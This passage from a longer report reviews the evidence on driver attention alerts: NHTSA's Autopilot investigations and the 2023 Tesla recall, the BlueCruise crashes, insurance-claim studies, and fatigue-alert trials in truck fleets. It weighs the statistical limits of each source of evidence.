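Some hazard alerts have evidence close to this standard. Forward collision warning sounds when a car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. Cars with the warning alone had a 27 percent lower rate of hitting the vehicle in front, and cars with both the warning and automatic braking had a 50 percent lower rate.

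Cicchino's result shows that an alert can prevent accidents, but the drivers in the study were mostly controlling their own speed. Many had also chosen to pay for the system, so they may have been more careful than other buyers. The result doesn't show how well an attention reminder works for someone who has been supervising an automated car for an hour.

### Autopilot crashes with hands on the wheel

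NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot produced the largest collection of evidence on attention reminders in real crashes. The agency opened the investigation in August 2021, after Teslas with Autopilot on repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at accident scenes.

By June 2022, the investigators had analysed 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 244 metres in that time.

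More detailed data were available for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the impact, yet every car had registered hands on the wheel. Only two of the drivers had received an attention reminder in the five minutes before the crash, and four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. The car had given most of these drivers no recent reminder to ignore, because its sensor, working as designed, had detected their hands on the wheel.

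Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact. Automatic braking started in about half.

NHTSA also had detailed logs for 43 crashes from a wider set, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before impact. This is weaker evidence, because a driver who suddenly sees an obstacle often grabs the wheel.

When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three types:

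| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | None listed |

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

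| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds before impact. At 110 km/h, a stationary obstacle five seconds away is 153 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 58 metres, which leaves the driver 3.1 seconds to start braking. That is slightly more than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues calculated, so many drivers could have stopped if they had been looking, but those who reacted more slowly might still have hit the obstacle at reduced speed.

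In the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The agency concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not adequately kept drivers' attention on the road, and that the drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". These real crashes involving ordinary owners are good evidence that having hands on the wheel is a poor measure of attention.

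It is less certain that all the drivers with five seconds or more were looking away. The video shows when a hazard came into view, but a driver may not have recognised it, or realised that the car would not stop, until later.

The investigation also can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented because, as with the Japanese ships' watch alarms, the files leave out everyone whose attention an alert regained in time to avoid an accident. It had no comparison group either, so it can't show how many of the 211 frontal crashes a better monitor would have prevented.

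### Autopilot and other makers' systems

NHTSA sent requests for information to 12 other carmakers and tested some of their cars. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with automation that was easy to switch on and worked in many places.

Part of the difference was that the other systems NHTSA tested, unlike Autopilot, resumed lane centring by themselves after the driver had steered. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers mostly used words like "assist".

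The steering design contributed directly to some crashes. In 55 of the crashes the agency studied in detail, the driver seems to have cancelled the automatic steering without noticing, while cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. These drivers had just moved the wheel, so a reminder to hold it wouldn't have helped much; they needed to know that the car had stopped steering.

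NHTSA doesn't rank carmakers by crash rate, and it warns that the available data can't support a simple ranking. Tesla's cars report many serious crashes automatically, while most other carmakers mainly wait for customers to file claims, so Tesla is likely to learn of a larger share of its crashes.

Tesla's data have gaps too. The company mostly receives data when a crash sets off an airbag, a seat belt tensioner or a similar device, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States set off an airbag. A damaged antenna or a lack of mobile coverage can also keep a car from reporting a crash. The investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not reported to the company.

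Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without its automation. A letter from Senator Markey's office quotes a Tesla claim of "85% less crashes", which rests on a method the company had revised. Such a figure means little unless the cars were driven on similar roads with and without automation.

Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, with or without automation. If 90 percent of automated miles but only 30 percent of manual miles are on highways, the crash rate is 0.65 with automation and 1.55 without it. The automation appears to prevent 58 percent of crashes, although in this example it prevents none. Even a fair comparison would test the automation as a whole, so it couldn't show how much of the benefit came from the attention reminders.

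### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with its automatic steering. The recall was a software update that the cars downloaded. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes five changes:

| Problem | Change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering by accident and don't notice | An optional setting switches on steering and cruise control with one pull instead of two. If the driver then overrides the steering, cruise control ends too and the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already on the road; drivers can change it, even while moving |
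| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Applies only on the approach |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension for repeated lapses | Depends on the car detecting the lapses |
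| Alerts are too small and too low | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

A driver can receive a strike after letting an alert escalate or after getting frequent warnings. Three strikes make a "strikeout", which forces Autopilot off. Autopilot is suspended for a week after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera. If every suspension follows that sequence, a driver can collect 9 or 15 strikes before it begins.

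Counting frequent warnings is a sensible addition. In the month-long trial with new Tesla drivers, nearly all alerts ended in the first stage, so a rule that counted only escalated alerts would have missed most lapses.

Tesla disputes the reasoning behind the recall. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company says it agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It describes the problem as driver misuse and concedes only that its controls "may not be sufficient" to prevent it in certain circumstances. On its customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla answers "Yes" when asked whether the cars are safe to drive, then explains that misuse may increase the risk of a collision.

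NHTSA, by contrast, presents its findings as consistent with Tesla's conclusion. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both accept that some drivers will stop supervising. Tesla holds those drivers responsible, but NHTSA had already said in 2022 that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. That seems the better view for a safety regulator, since blaming the driver doesn't protect the people in the stopped car.

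### The query into the recall

NHTSA opened a second investigation on the day it closed the first, to check whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had unintentionally turned off the automated steering. None of the 20 crashes had a reported injury.

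These crashes show that the update didn't prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address, but they can't show whether it prevented any. The agency had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes in the roughly four and a half months between the recall and the opening of the query come to fewer than five a month.

The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show a drop of three-quarters. The later count was preliminary, some crash reports had probably not arrived, and only part of the fleet had the update for the whole period. The number of miles driven with the update is also missing.

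The agency also tested the new alerts at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its testers could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, so the update seems not to have changed the timing of the first alert in that condition. The test does not show whether the timing changed for cars whose camera has a clear view of the driver.

NHTSA then asked Tesla for the data needed for a proper evaluation. It requested the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and the mileage with Autopilot off. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the recall would prevent, and how it had calculated this. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to answer.

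Hardly any cars remain without the update, which makes a simple comparison difficult. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of the total, had received it by January 2026. Analysts can still use the early weeks, when some cars had the update and others were waiting. But cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware received it first, so the two groups differed in more than the update.

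A carmaker that updates its cars remotely could measure the effect of alerts much better. If Tesla had sent the update to a random half of its two million cars first, and each car had driven 100 miles a week on Autopilot, each half would have covered 355 million miles in about three and a half weeks. At one crash per million miles, that would be enough to detect a 20 percent reduction. If the relevant crashes were ten times rarer, detecting the same reduction would take about 35 weeks. Delaying a safety update for half the owners raises an ethical problem, but Tesla was already sending it out in stages.

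Tesla has kept changing how it monitors drivers. According to its 2024 release notes, version 12.4 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system that also works on city streets, made the cabin camera the main check on attention. The car goes back to measuring force on the wheel when the camera can't see the driver well. The camera is probably a better proxy for attention than wheel force, but every such change makes it harder to credit a later fall in crashes to the recall.

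In October 2024, NHTSA also opened an evaluation of how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility. Its decision to extend that work lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The resulting analysis (NHTSA, 2026) examines whether the system detects when its view of the road has degraded and gives the driver a hazard alert in time to respond.

### What single crashes can tell

Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) covers three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was reportedly on. They also noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records.

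A report that the automation was on does not by itself show what caused a crash. For the recall query, NHTSA counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. In one Texas crash, a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Reminders to watch the road are not designed to prevent that kind of override.

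The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a small number of accidents in depth. Its investigation of the 2018 crash in Mountain View, in which the driver was probably playing a phone game, shows why the timing of alerts matters. The car had given him two visual alerts and one audible alert during the drive, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute before the crash, it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds, but not in the final six. He had responded to the earlier alerts, but they had no lasting effect on what he was doing.

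Ford's BlueCruise, by contrast, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. The NTSB opened investigations into two BlueCruise crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In both, a Mustang Mach-E hit stopped cars on a highway at night, and three people died in total. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with driving under the influence, which a gaze monitor isn't designed to detect.

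These crashes show that a camera doesn't prevent every collision with a stopped car, but without the number of miles driven with each system, they can't show whether cameras work better than torque sensors. An in-depth investigation can reveal details missing from crash statistics, such as whether the driver was looking at the road, whether the car gave an alert, and how much time was left before impact.

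### Insurance claims and crash rates

Insurers have data on far more crashes and on cars that didn't crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares the number of claims per insured year for cars with different equipment. In 2024, the two institutes published studies of Nissan and BMW models. The studies compared cars that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic braking, with cars that also had partial driving automation.

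The studies found little evidence that the automation prevented additional crashes. David Harkey of IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience and shouldn't be mistaken for a safety technology.

This research comes closer than the Autopilot investigation to meeting the standard for showing prevention, because it measures accidents and exposure and has a comparison group. It gives strong reason to doubt that partial automation makes driving much safer, because if the systems prevented most crashes, as some advertising implies, the difference should appear in insurance claims.

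A smaller effect could easily go undetected. Insurance claims don't normally record whether the automation was on. Suppose only one claim in ten comes from driving with it on. If better reminders prevented a fifth of those crashes, total claims would fall by 2 percent, and researchers would need about 39,000 claims in the comparison group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. For the same reason, automation could make drivers noticeably more dangerous while it is on without changing total claims much.

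The studies didn't test attention reminders separately from automation, because the cars with automation came with reminders and the other cars had neither. The combination showed no benefit, which could mean that the automation had no effect on safety, or that it made drivers less attentive and the reminders made up for it. In the second case, removing the reminders might increase crashes.

Insurers could isolate the effect of attention reminders by comparing claims before and after a carmaker changes only the reminders, as Volvo dealers partly did during the Boston trial. Insurers would need to know when each car received the new software and how many miles it drove with the automation on. Carmakers have this information for connected cars.

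### Fatigue alerts in truck fleets

Trucking companies can measure the effect of alerts more easily than carmakers because they own the vehicles and know when the drivers are working. In *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*, Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) analysed data from an Australian fleet whose trucks had a camera that tracked drivers' eyelids.

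At first, the system recorded signs of fatigue but gave no feedback. It then began to alert drivers with a sound and a vibration. In the last stage, staff monitoring the system around the clock also notified the company, which contacted the driver.

| Feedback | Fatigue events, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Alert in the cab | 34 |
| Alert in the cab and contact from the company | 5 |

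The alert was associated with a 66 percent drop in fatigue events, and when the company was also involved, the drop was 95 percent. Events also became shorter and happened later in the trip.

These are large effects in ordinary work, and they suggest that an alert is more useful when a supervisor acts on it. A chime can wake a tired driver for a moment, but a supervisor can change the schedule, arrange a replacement, or tell the driver to stop and sleep.

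Yet the study doesn't isolate either effect. The stages ran one after another, and no group went without feedback throughout, so other changes in the fleet could have contributed. The researchers couldn't follow individual drivers with the data they had, so some of the drop could reflect a change in who was driving. One of the researchers worked for Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems.

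The same camera triggers the alerts and supplies the count of fatigue events. If an alert makes a drowsy driver open his eyes, the system records shorter or fewer events, though the driver may remain nearly as tired.

A study with a control group found less benefit from in-cab signals. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) compared three groups of drivers. One group received no feedback, another saw warning lights in the cab, and a third had the lights and also coaching from a supervisor, who used video of their driving. Risky driving fell significantly more in the coached group than in the group without feedback, but the lights alone made no significant difference.

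The lights responded to manoeuvres such as hard braking, so the study didn't directly test fatigue alerts. Drivers may be less inclined to change a habit because of a light than to open their eyes at a loud noise. But both studies suggest that the employer's involvement was an important part of the benefit, and owners of private cars have no employer watching the alerts.

Neither study used crashes as its outcome. If fatigue events cause one in ten of a fleet's crashes, and those crashes fall in proportion to the events, a 66 percent drop in events would prevent 6.6 percent of all crashes. A study would need about 3,500 crashes in its comparison group to detect that reliably. Several large fleets would have to pool their records and run some trucks with the camera recording but the alert switched off.
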